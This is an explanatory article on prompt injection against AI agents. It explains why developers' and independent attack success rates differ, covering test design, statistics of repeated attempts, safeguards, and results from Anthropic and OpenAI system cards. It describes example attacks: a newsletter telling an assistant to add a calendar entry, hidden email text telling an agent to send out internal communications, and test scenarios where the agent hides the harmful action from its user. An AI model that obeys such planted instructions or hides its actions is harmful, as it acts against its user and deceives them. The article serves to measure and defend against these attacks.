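# Prompt injection against AI agents: why developers' and independent attack success rates differ

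## What a prompt injection test of an agent measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those it should follow. The attack matters most for agents, systems in which a model searches the web, edits files, sends messages or buys things on a user's behalf. Model developers and outside researchers test agents by attacking them, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. Published rates range from almost zero to above 90%. Comparing them requires knowing how the testers set up each test and what they counted as a success.

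### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

The model in an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as opening a web page or sending an email. In a repeating loop, the harness sends the model the user's request and a record of everything done so far, and the model produces a next step, often a tool request. The harness carries out that request and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to produce another step.

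Much of that record comes from people the user has never met. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents, traces the weakness to the mixing of the user's instruction with the content of web pages, because the agent cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data. Developers train models to rank sources of text by authority, but this ranking is a learned tendency rather than a barrier in the software, and it can fail.

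Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread email. One message is a newsletter from a garden centre, and the sender has added a sentence asking AI assistants to enter the spring sale in the reader's calendar. The assistant requests the list of unread messages and opens each one. When it opens the newsletter, the harness copies the full text into the record, below the user's request. The model's input now contains two passages that look like requests. If the model continues with the summary, the injection has failed. If it calls the calendar tool instead, the harness carries out the call, because the user gave the assistant access to her calendar during setup. She receives an accurate summary and, some weeks later, a reminder she didn't ask for.

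A calendar entry does no harm, but an attacker could use the same steps to deliver a harmful instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model, describes an email whose hidden text tells the agent to send out all recent internal communications. Anthropic considers the attack especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions. It also notes that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a specific victim. According to *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, anyone who can post a review or comment, or send a calendar invitation, can plant such instructions.

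### Who attacks, and through which channel

The newsletter is a case of indirect injection, in which an outside attacker controls only some third-party content that the agent reads during its task. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Anthropic defines prompt injection as instructions hidden in tool results, so its use of the term covers only indirect injection.

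OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful assistance. Unlike in a prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and nobody hijacks an agent that works for someone else. A model's resistance to jailbreaks therefore doesn't directly measure how it will treat a hostile email.

Researchers use "direct injection" for at least two situations. OpenAI uses it for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, which come from the system or from the developer who built a product on the model. For instance, a tutoring service might instruct its model to give hints and never full answers. A student who persuades the model to write out the answer has carried out a direct injection in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI also calls these cases violations of the "instruction hierarchy", and its tests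 of that hierarchy cover conflicts between system and user, system and developer, and developer and user instructions. One of the tests has "jailbreak" in its name, which shows how loosely the terms are used.

Wang and colleagues use "direct" for an attack in which an outsider's text replaces the user's request or adds to it. This is much harder for a model to resist. The tutoring model can refuse the student because a rule outranks his request. An agent has no such rule when an outsider has altered its user's request, because the hostile instruction arrives through the channel the agent is meant to obey. The agent can resist only by recognising that the action itself is harmful or out of place.

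| Attack | Attacker | Channel under the attacker's control | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | An outsider | Content that the agent reads during a task | An action that the user did not ask for |
| Direct injection (OpenAI) | The user | The user's own messages | To override system or developer instructions |
| Direct injection (Wang and colleagues) | An outsider with access to the user's input | The user's request | To replace or extend the user's task |
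| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own messages | Help that the model's training teaches it to refuse |

Whether direct or indirect attacks succeed more often can depend on what a test means by those terms. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, which makes direct attacks look like the lesser problem. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with direct attacks succeeding in 77% to 92% of runs, more often than indirect attacks did in any configuration they tried. These findings do not conflict, because they concern different attackers.

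### The parts of a test

Every prompt injection test of an agent combines a scenario, an attack, a target model, a harness, any safeguards, a limit on attempts and a success check. Changing just one of these can change the result.

In the public attack competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, each scenario specifies a harmless user task, where the attacker's text goes, the harmful action the attacker wants, and the criteria for success. The 41 scenarios cover three kinds of environment, or surfaces: 18 use tool calls, 15 coding and 8 a computer desktop. A scenario also fixes what the attacker controls and knows. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training environments in which the attacker might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. Wang and colleagues let the attacker control only reviews, ratings and product details, reasoning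 that a real seller or reviewer controls nothing more. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation so far and know the exact action to aim for, and describe this as more permissive than typical real conditions. In *WASP* (2025), Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues criticized earlier tests of web agents for using unrealistic scenarios, giving the attacker too much power or looking only at single isolated steps.

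An attack's success also depends on what the attacker asks for. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, planted text meant to steer a shopping agent to a particular product worked in 71% of runs when the product was in the category the user wanted, and in 31% when it was from another category. Presumably an instruction that resembles the user's request is harder for the model to recognize as an attack.

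The attack is the planted text. Testers may write it beforehand and replay it unchanged, reuse text that succeeded against another model, or have a person or program revise it based on the target's responses. Anthropic warns that a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may handle familiar patterns and still fail against new ones.

An attack's success rate depends on the harness as well as the model, so a rate reported for "GPT-5" is incomplete unless the harness is named. The harness can determine whether the attack reaches the model at all. Some agents receive a web page as filtered HTML, some as an accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers provide for screen readers) and some as a screenshot. According to *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, converting a page from one form to another may remove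 or alter the injection. An agent can then look robust because its harness happened to discard the injection. The harness also changes how much the choice of model matters. Wang and colleagues ran two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini-2.5-Flash raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse.

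Safeguards are protections outside the model. Anthropic uses two kinds in its agent products. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks tool requests that appear dangerous. In the garden-centre case, a probe might catch the sentence in the newsletter, and a classifier might stop the calendar entry. Testers can turn safeguards off to measure the model, or leave them on to come closer to measuring the product. Anthropic reports both results for browser use, but notes that its product Claude Cowork never runs without safeguards. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret, because when Anthropic tested competitors' models through their public interfaces, it could not establish whether safeguards were active.

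The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at one scenario. Anthropic allowed 200 in its coding tests and 10 in its browser tests. Since a single success may be all an attacker needs, a success rate for one try and a rate for many tries measure different things. Readers cannot tell which kind of rate they are looking at unless they know the budget.

Finally, testers need a way to decide whether the attack worked. A program can compare the agent's tool requests with the forbidden one, which is precise but limited to what the programmer foresaw. A language model can judge the whole run, which is more flexible but less exact. The judge that Wang and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 91% of its verdicts about attack success. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its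 final reply concealed this from the user. If the agent performed the action but told the user, the attack would count as a failure in those scenarios but as a success in a test that checks only the agent's actions.

### From exposure to damage

An attack must pass through several stages between the planted text and the harm, and it can stop at any of them. The agent must first come across the text. It may then follow only part of the instruction, such as looking up the date of the garden centre's sale. The attack does damage only if the agent completes the harmful action.

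An agent may never reach the planted text during a test, which lowers the measured attack success rate. When Wang and colleagues gave BrowserUse a shopping task, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began at the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that began directly at the planted text. After reading through the runs, they concluded that the agent was no more susceptible in the second case, but had often failed at the ordinary part of the task in the first and never reached the attack. A less capable agent can therefore score better on security than a more capable one, and the same agent may appear to become less secure as its general ability improves. Anthropic removes this effect from its browser test by selecting environments in which the agent always views the attack. This measures the model's resistance more cleanly, but doesn't measure how often a user's agent would encounter hostile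 text.

OpenAI has published one experiment that separates the stages. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, which contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI classifies the experiment as communication between agents rather than prompt injection, but the mechanism is close to that of an indirect attack. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, as the designers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27%, and OpenAI observed none of the specified harmful actions. The result for Astra therefore ranges from at least 97.5% to zero, depending on which stage is counted.

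A test also needs to check whether the agent completed the user's own task. In the invented inbox, the attack succeeded and the summary was still correct, so a user who looked only at the summary would have noticed nothing. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". They also record the opposite case, in which the planted text disrupts the user's task without achieving the attacker's aim. Defences can disrupt the task too, so an agent with a low attack success rate may have stopped doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which the detection tool PromptGuard discarded any document that it flagged. Under one attack, the agent behind it finished only 16% of the users' real tasks.

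### Two figures that seem to disagree

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect prompt injection attacks in its internal evaluation, so about 0.2% succeeded. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, published within a few months of OpenAI's result, indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. These rates are at least 200 times OpenAI's.

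Developers' and independent attack success rates may not measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues tested older models inside two particular browser agents, in one online shop, with templates they had already tried on other models. OpenAI tested a new model against attacks from its own automated attacker, after using the same approach to train that model. Who ran the test cannot be the whole explanation, because figures also differ within a single system card. On a set of attacks from the competition organiser Gray Swan, OpenAI gives a version of Astra with safeguards enabled an estimated attack success rate of 8.5%, about forty times the internal figure. The two tests used different attacks and also counted success differently. The internal figure is an average per query to the model, while the 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

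## How an attack success rate is calculated

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers choose what to count in the numerator and denominator. OpenAI, for instance, calculated its two figures for GPT-6 Astra in different ways. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both survival rates can be correct and still not show which treatment is better. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to prompt injection.

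### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose testers attack an agent in n scenarios and make k attempts at each. The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, n × k. The scenario-level rate is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by n. With one attempt per scenario, the two rates are equal. Further attempts can raise the scenario-level rate but cannot lower it, while the attempt-level rate may stay the same.

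The scenario-level rate in a test is an estimate of a probability: the chance that an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, though the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same formula to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses for each harmful request, while the rival drew one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try yields at least one success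 98% of the time.

The number of attempts can affect the success rate even when no attack technique is used. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, their judge model classified none as successes. With 100 answers per request, it classified at least one as a success for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

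When an attack is tried k times on each item, evaluators usually choose to count the item as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares this rule with a stricter one that requires all k attempts to succeed. With five independent attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time scores 99.999% under the usual rule and 59% under the strict one. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, while the strict rule measures how reliable the attack is.

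### When some scenarios are easier than others

Real scenarios vary in how hard they are to break. If half the scenarios in a test have a success probability of zero per attempt and half have 2%, the average is 1%. With 100 attempts at each scenario, applying the formula to that average predicts that the attacker will break 63% of the scenarios. The expected share is actually 43%, because the attacker can expect to break none of the first half and 87% of the second. Repeated successes in a scenario that has already been broken raise the attempt-level rate but not the scenario-level rate.

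In general, applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average success probability gives an upper bound on the expected scenario-level rate. The formula is concave in p because its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), is never positive. Its curve rises steeply near zero and then flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average.

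Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect when they changed a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. As the temperature rose, the single-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed. Many requests became slightly less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for them.

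The bound assumes that attempts at the same scenario are independent, but they may not be. Suppose an attacker has ten different texts, exactly one of which works in each scenario, and the model always reacts to a text in the same way. One attempt in ten succeeds, but an attacker who tries all ten texts succeeds in every scenario, while the formula gives only 65%. An attacker whose chances improve from one attempt to the next can also exceed the bound.

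### Claude Opus 5's coding test

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic publishes both for its coding test, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 8,000 in all. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts (about 45) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

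If each attempt had a 0.56% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200, or about 67%. Attacks would then have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, twice as many as they did. The successes must therefore cluster in a few scenarios.

The 13 scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded averaged three or four successes each, or 1.7% of attempts. A test would produce roughly the published figures if attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time in each of 13 scenarios and never in the other 27. It would also produce them if one very weak scenario accounted for 33 of the successes and twelve others for one each. The two published rates would be roughly the same in both cases, but a company whose own use of the agent resembles the weakest scenario would face a higher risk in the second. Successes can be even more concentrated. In Anthropic's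 computer-use test of the same model, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

The 27 surviving coding scenarios are not necessarily immune either. A scenario with a success probability of 0.1% has an 82% chance of surviving 200 independent attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far off forecasts can be as a result in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made 100 jailbreak attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, put each request's observed success rate into the formula, and averaged the results to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 12 percentage points and were nearly always too low. If a request withstood the first 100 attempts, the formula predicts a zero chance of success for any number of attempts.

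Their method treats the success probabilities as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to the number of successes for each request. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is smaller, and the decline slower, when more requests have probabilities close to zero. The method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. Both shortcuts are less accurate because of the same concave curve. Using one average for all scenarios predicts too many breaks, while using a noisy estimate for each scenario predicts too few.

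The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Feng and colleagues compared a method that randomly alters letters with one that uses a model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random method succeeded less often than the trained model with one attempt, but more often with 15. A ranking of attacks, or of models, therefore holds only for the number of attempts used in the test.

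### What a zero shows

When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. The true success rate could still be above zero. A common upper bound is the success probability p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time. It is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

If n counts attempts, it is 1,290 and the upper limit is about 0.23%. If n counts scenarios, it is 129 and the limit is about 2.3%. These limits would be equivalent if all attempts were independent and had the same probability of success, since a 0.23% chance per attempt amounts to about 2.3% over ten attempts. But attempts at one scenario share a page and a task, and often the attacker's basic idea. If the ten attempts at each scenario always succeeded or failed together, 1,290 attempts would provide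 no more information than 129. The 2.3% limit is safer to quote because it requires no assumption about how attempts within a scenario are related.

Other studies report Wilson intervals, which have somewhat higher limits because they split the 5% between both sides of the estimate. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses them for results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect injection against agents that use tools. Two template attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 144 pairings of a user task with an injected task, and the paper gives an upper limit of 2.60%. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents leak data, reports several success rates of zero for GPT-4o, each from only 20 trials.

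| Result with no successes | Trials | Limit from (1 − p)^n = 0.05 | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in a browser, by attempts | 1,290 | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| Opus 5 in a browser, by scenarios | 129 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Two templates on AgentDojo (*Learning to Inject*) | 144 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| One attack class against GPT-4o (*The Framing Gap*) | 20 | 14% | 16% |

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. *The Framing Gap* distinguishes three sources of variation in an attack success rate, and a Wilson interval covers only one of them. It doesn't cover changes in wording, so a reworded version of the same attack may succeed far more often than the interval suggests. Anthropic's 129 browser environments are likewise a curated set, with attacks from professional red-teamers. The result of zero successes is still somewhat informative, because attackers succeeded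 in 11 of the 129 environments when the safeguards were off, which shows that the test could produce successes.

### Choosing the denominator

In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and try again before asking for a verdict. The organisers call each try a chat and each request for a verdict a submission. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. Counted by scenario, it is 100%, because in each of the 41 scenarios an attack succeeded against at least one of the 13 models.

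The organisers publish rates per chat. The rate per submission is higher because participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it, so they could hold back failures. The rate per chat can understate success, because it counts any success that a participant never submitted as a failure. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so a pooled rate gives the most weight to those on which they spent the most effort.

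Dividing successful attacks by the number of model queries instead of the number of runs can lower the rate further. An agent may query its model 20 times during one task. If one of those queries leads to the forbidden action, the attack success rate for that task is 100% per run but 5% per query.

The success rate per attempt also depends on when the attacker stops. Suppose an attacker has a budget of ten attempts for each of two scenarios, and half of all attempts succeed in the first scenario while none succeed in the second. An attacker who uses the whole budget has an expected success rate of 25%. An attacker who moves on after the first success makes about two attempts at the first scenario and ten at the second, which gives one success in about 12 attempts, or 8%. The scenario-level rate is practically the same for both attackers.

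### Choosing the attacks

When testers replay stored attacks, the success rate depends partly on which attacks they chose to store. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from their competition by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. The great majority of attempts in the competition had failed. A later benchmark from the same organisers was more selective. According to Anthropic, it consists of 1,130 attacks that showed high transferability, meaning that they worked against several models. Selecting attacks in this way raises the rate above what a typical participant's attack would achieve. It also affects models unequally. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

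Selection can also lower a rate. For safety reasons, Dziemian and colleagues published only a small part of their collection in full, including 95 attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen but had not transferred to any closed-source model. A researcher who ran those 95 attacks against the closed-source models from the competition should expect a rate near zero. That rate would reflect how the organisers chose the attacks and would be weak evidence of the models' security.

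A subtler form of selection occurs when testers try many attacks and report the best. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between measuring the best attack on the same items used to find it and measuring it on new ones. Suppose testers try 100 attack templates on the same 40 scenarios, and each template has a true success rate of 5%. The best template will typically score about 15% by luck, but its expected score on 40 new scenarios is 5%. Researchers use "Top-1" both for the best attack's success rate and for the share of items on which at least one attack worked, so readers can't tell from the label alone which one was calculated.

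### Deciding what counts as a success

The success check can affect the measured rate more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues judged the same jailbreak attacks by several rules. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. A keyword rule, which counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A judge model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was gave 2.7%. The researchers did not validate that judge against human labels, but their own reading of the responses explains much of the gap. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

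Even a fairly accurate judge distorts low rates. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Take a true rate of 0.2% and a judge that catches 90% of successes and mislabels 1% of failures. The measured rate is about 1.2%, six times the truth, and most of the recorded successes are errors. A larger attempt budget makes this worse. With 200 attempts at a scenario that never actually falls, a judge that errs on 1% of failures has an 87% chance of reporting at least one success. Because two models can produce responses that are unequally hard to judge, the same judge can also create a difference between models that are equally secure.

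For agents, a programmatic check like the one in Anthropic's browser test avoids much of this, but testers still have to decide which outcomes the attack caused. *The Framing Gap* runs each task on a clean page and on a poisoned one, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent behaves safely on the clean page and leaks data on the poisoned page. This keeps the agent's ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate.

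When a judge gives a score instead of a verdict, testers must also choose a threshold for success. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which studies direct injection by sending hostile messages straight to a customer-service agent, counts scores of 4 and above as successes and repeats the analysis with a stricter cut-off. Dziemian and colleagues required the agent's final reply to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. They took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. They applied it in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and in the other seven, success depended only on the agent's actions. Their overall rate therefore averages scenarios with different definitions of success.

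## What developers report from their own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish prompt injection results for their new models, but they choose different attackers and count different things. Anthropic gives separate results for coding, computer use and the browser, each with safeguards off and on, so readers can compare results that differ in only one factor. OpenAI mostly gives averages, measured against an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. Both companies' lowest attack success rates are close to zero, but in Anthropic's data, the rate for one model on one surface differs about four hundredfold between safeguards off and on.

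### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic used an external attack tool, Shade from the competition organiser Gray Swan, in two of its tests of Claude Opus 5. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers to improve its attacks step by step. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the agent operates a graphical interface directly.

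The third test covers agents that browse the web. It has 129 environments, with ten attempts at each, and the attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The agent runs in the harness of the product Claude Cowork. Anthropic kept the environments out of training.

Shade, the coding attacker, had the advantage of practising on the same 40 scenarios that appear in the test. But it practised against earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to the newest ones, which is a handicap against Opus 5. Anthropic does not name the earlier models. If Claude Opus 4.8 was one of them, Shade's attacks fit it better than they fit Opus 5, which makes Opus 5's improvement look larger than it is.

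The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines the company's probes with its classifier for tool requests.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
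|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |

### New models on the same test

The browser results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show most clearly what a new model changes, because both models were tested in the same environments, with the same harness and attempt budget, and with safeguards off. Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. They succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments with Opus 4.8 and in 11 with Opus 5.

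In coding, the attempt-level rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% between the same two models, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40. The upgrade therefore protects less against an attacker who can try 200 times than the drop in the attempt-level rate suggests.

More capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 its most capable generally available model, and the Claude Mythos 5 system card extends its findings on agentic attacks to Fable 5. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable line of models. The agent always views the attack in this test, so Sonnet 5's lower rate is not a result of failing to reach the planted text. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

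Sonnet 5 does not lead everywhere, either. In computer use, attacks succeeded against it almost three times as often as against Mythos 5. A broad summary can hide such differences. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic called the model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attacks on agents. The July results support this description for browser use, where the two models are within two percentage points of each other, but in coding the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 is about 16 times the rate against Mythos 5.

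The thinking setting can change a single model's attack success rate considerably, in either direction. In coding, attacks succeeded in 17.44% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without extended thinking and 7.03% with it. In the browser, the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). For Opus 5, the two settings give similar rates on all three surfaces. A developer who builds on Opus 4.8 therefore needs to know which setting a published rate refers to, and cannot assume that extended thinking makes the agent harder to hijack.

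### What safeguards add

Turning on auto mode changed the browser results more than replacing the model did. Red-teamers' successes against Opus 4.8 fell from about 406 in 1,290 attempts to one. Mythos 5 was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 without auto mode, and the attack success rate against it fell from 29.7% to zero. With auto mode on, the four models' results were practically indistinguishable.

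Press coverage gave much of the credit to the newest model. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article reported the zero across 129 scenarios and limited the claim to Anthropic's own software. The other rows of the table suggest that the safeguards were responsible, since Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also reached zero and only one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8. For someone who uses Opus 5 in another company's browser agent, without auto mode, the 3.70% figure is a closer guide.

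The probes alone have a weaker and less consistent effect. They reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. For Mythos 5 in coding, successes fell only from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. That rise is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why a filter would help an attacker. Anthropic makes the same point about Opus 5 in computer use with thinking turned off, where the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with the probes on, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts.

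The zero success rates in the browser tests are harder to judge because Anthropic does not report whether the red-teamers wrote their attacks with auto mode on, or how many harmless actions auto mode blocked. An attack written to persuade a model may fail against a filter simply because its author never tried to get past one. Without a count of blocked harmless actions, the results show the benefit of the safeguards but not how much they hinder users.

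Safeguards, like models, have versions. In a browser test published with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic compared the safeguards from the first preview of its browser extension with an improved set. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
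| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped only one in twenty of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5, while the improved set stopped more than four in five. Attack success rates measured "with safeguards" before and after the change therefore apply to quite different products.

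The two browser tests also show why rates from successive system cards do not show a trend. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% without safeguards in 2025, and the later Opus 4.8 had 31.5% in 2026. The increase more likely reflects a harder test than a more vulnerable model, because professional red-teamers had replaced the automated attacker and Anthropic had selected new environments.

### Coding, desktop and browser

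The difference between surfaces was largest for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Citing the model's system card, from February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. With a graphical interface and extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

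In the Opus 5 tests, at least, coding tools and graphical interfaces have separate sets of scenarios, so a gap between them also reflects differences in task difficulty and attacker goals. VentureBeat, however, describes the comparison as moving the same attack from one surface to another. One plausible reason graphical interfaces are weaker is that the agent sees hostile text on the same screen as the buttons and messages it is supposed to use. A coding tool returns results in a more regular form, which may make an injected instruction stand out.

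For newer models, the gap between coding and computer use has almost disappeared. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 7.14% in computer use. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.56% and 0.54%. Both models now have their highest success rate per attempt in the browser, although the browser tests use different attackers.

The 7.03% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding is also surprising, because the rate for the earlier Opus 4.6 was zero. Either the later model is more vulnerable to prompt injection in coding tasks, or Anthropic tested it with a stronger attacker and harder scenarios. The published rates don't show which explanation is right.

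### GPT-Red as trainer and examiner

OpenAI built its own attacker, a language model called GPT-Red, and trained it by self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defender models learn at the same time by competing. GPT-Red plants a text, observes how the defender responds, and tries again. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn a reward when they resist the attack and still complete the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing the task. As the defenders improve, familiar attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

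OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. In its paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI attributes the gains in robustness to jointly scaling the attacker's search for attacks, the computing power for self-play, and the range of environments.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3.

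OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Both rates count scenarios with at least one successful attack, so they depend on how many attempts each side made. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that GPT-Red is a serious opponent for an OpenAI model facing it for the first time.

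OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-6 Astra on attacks from a continuation of the same approach, when it tested both models with GPT-Red. The table converts the defender success rates OpenAI published into failure rates.

| Model | Direct attacks (user against system or developer) | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
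| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

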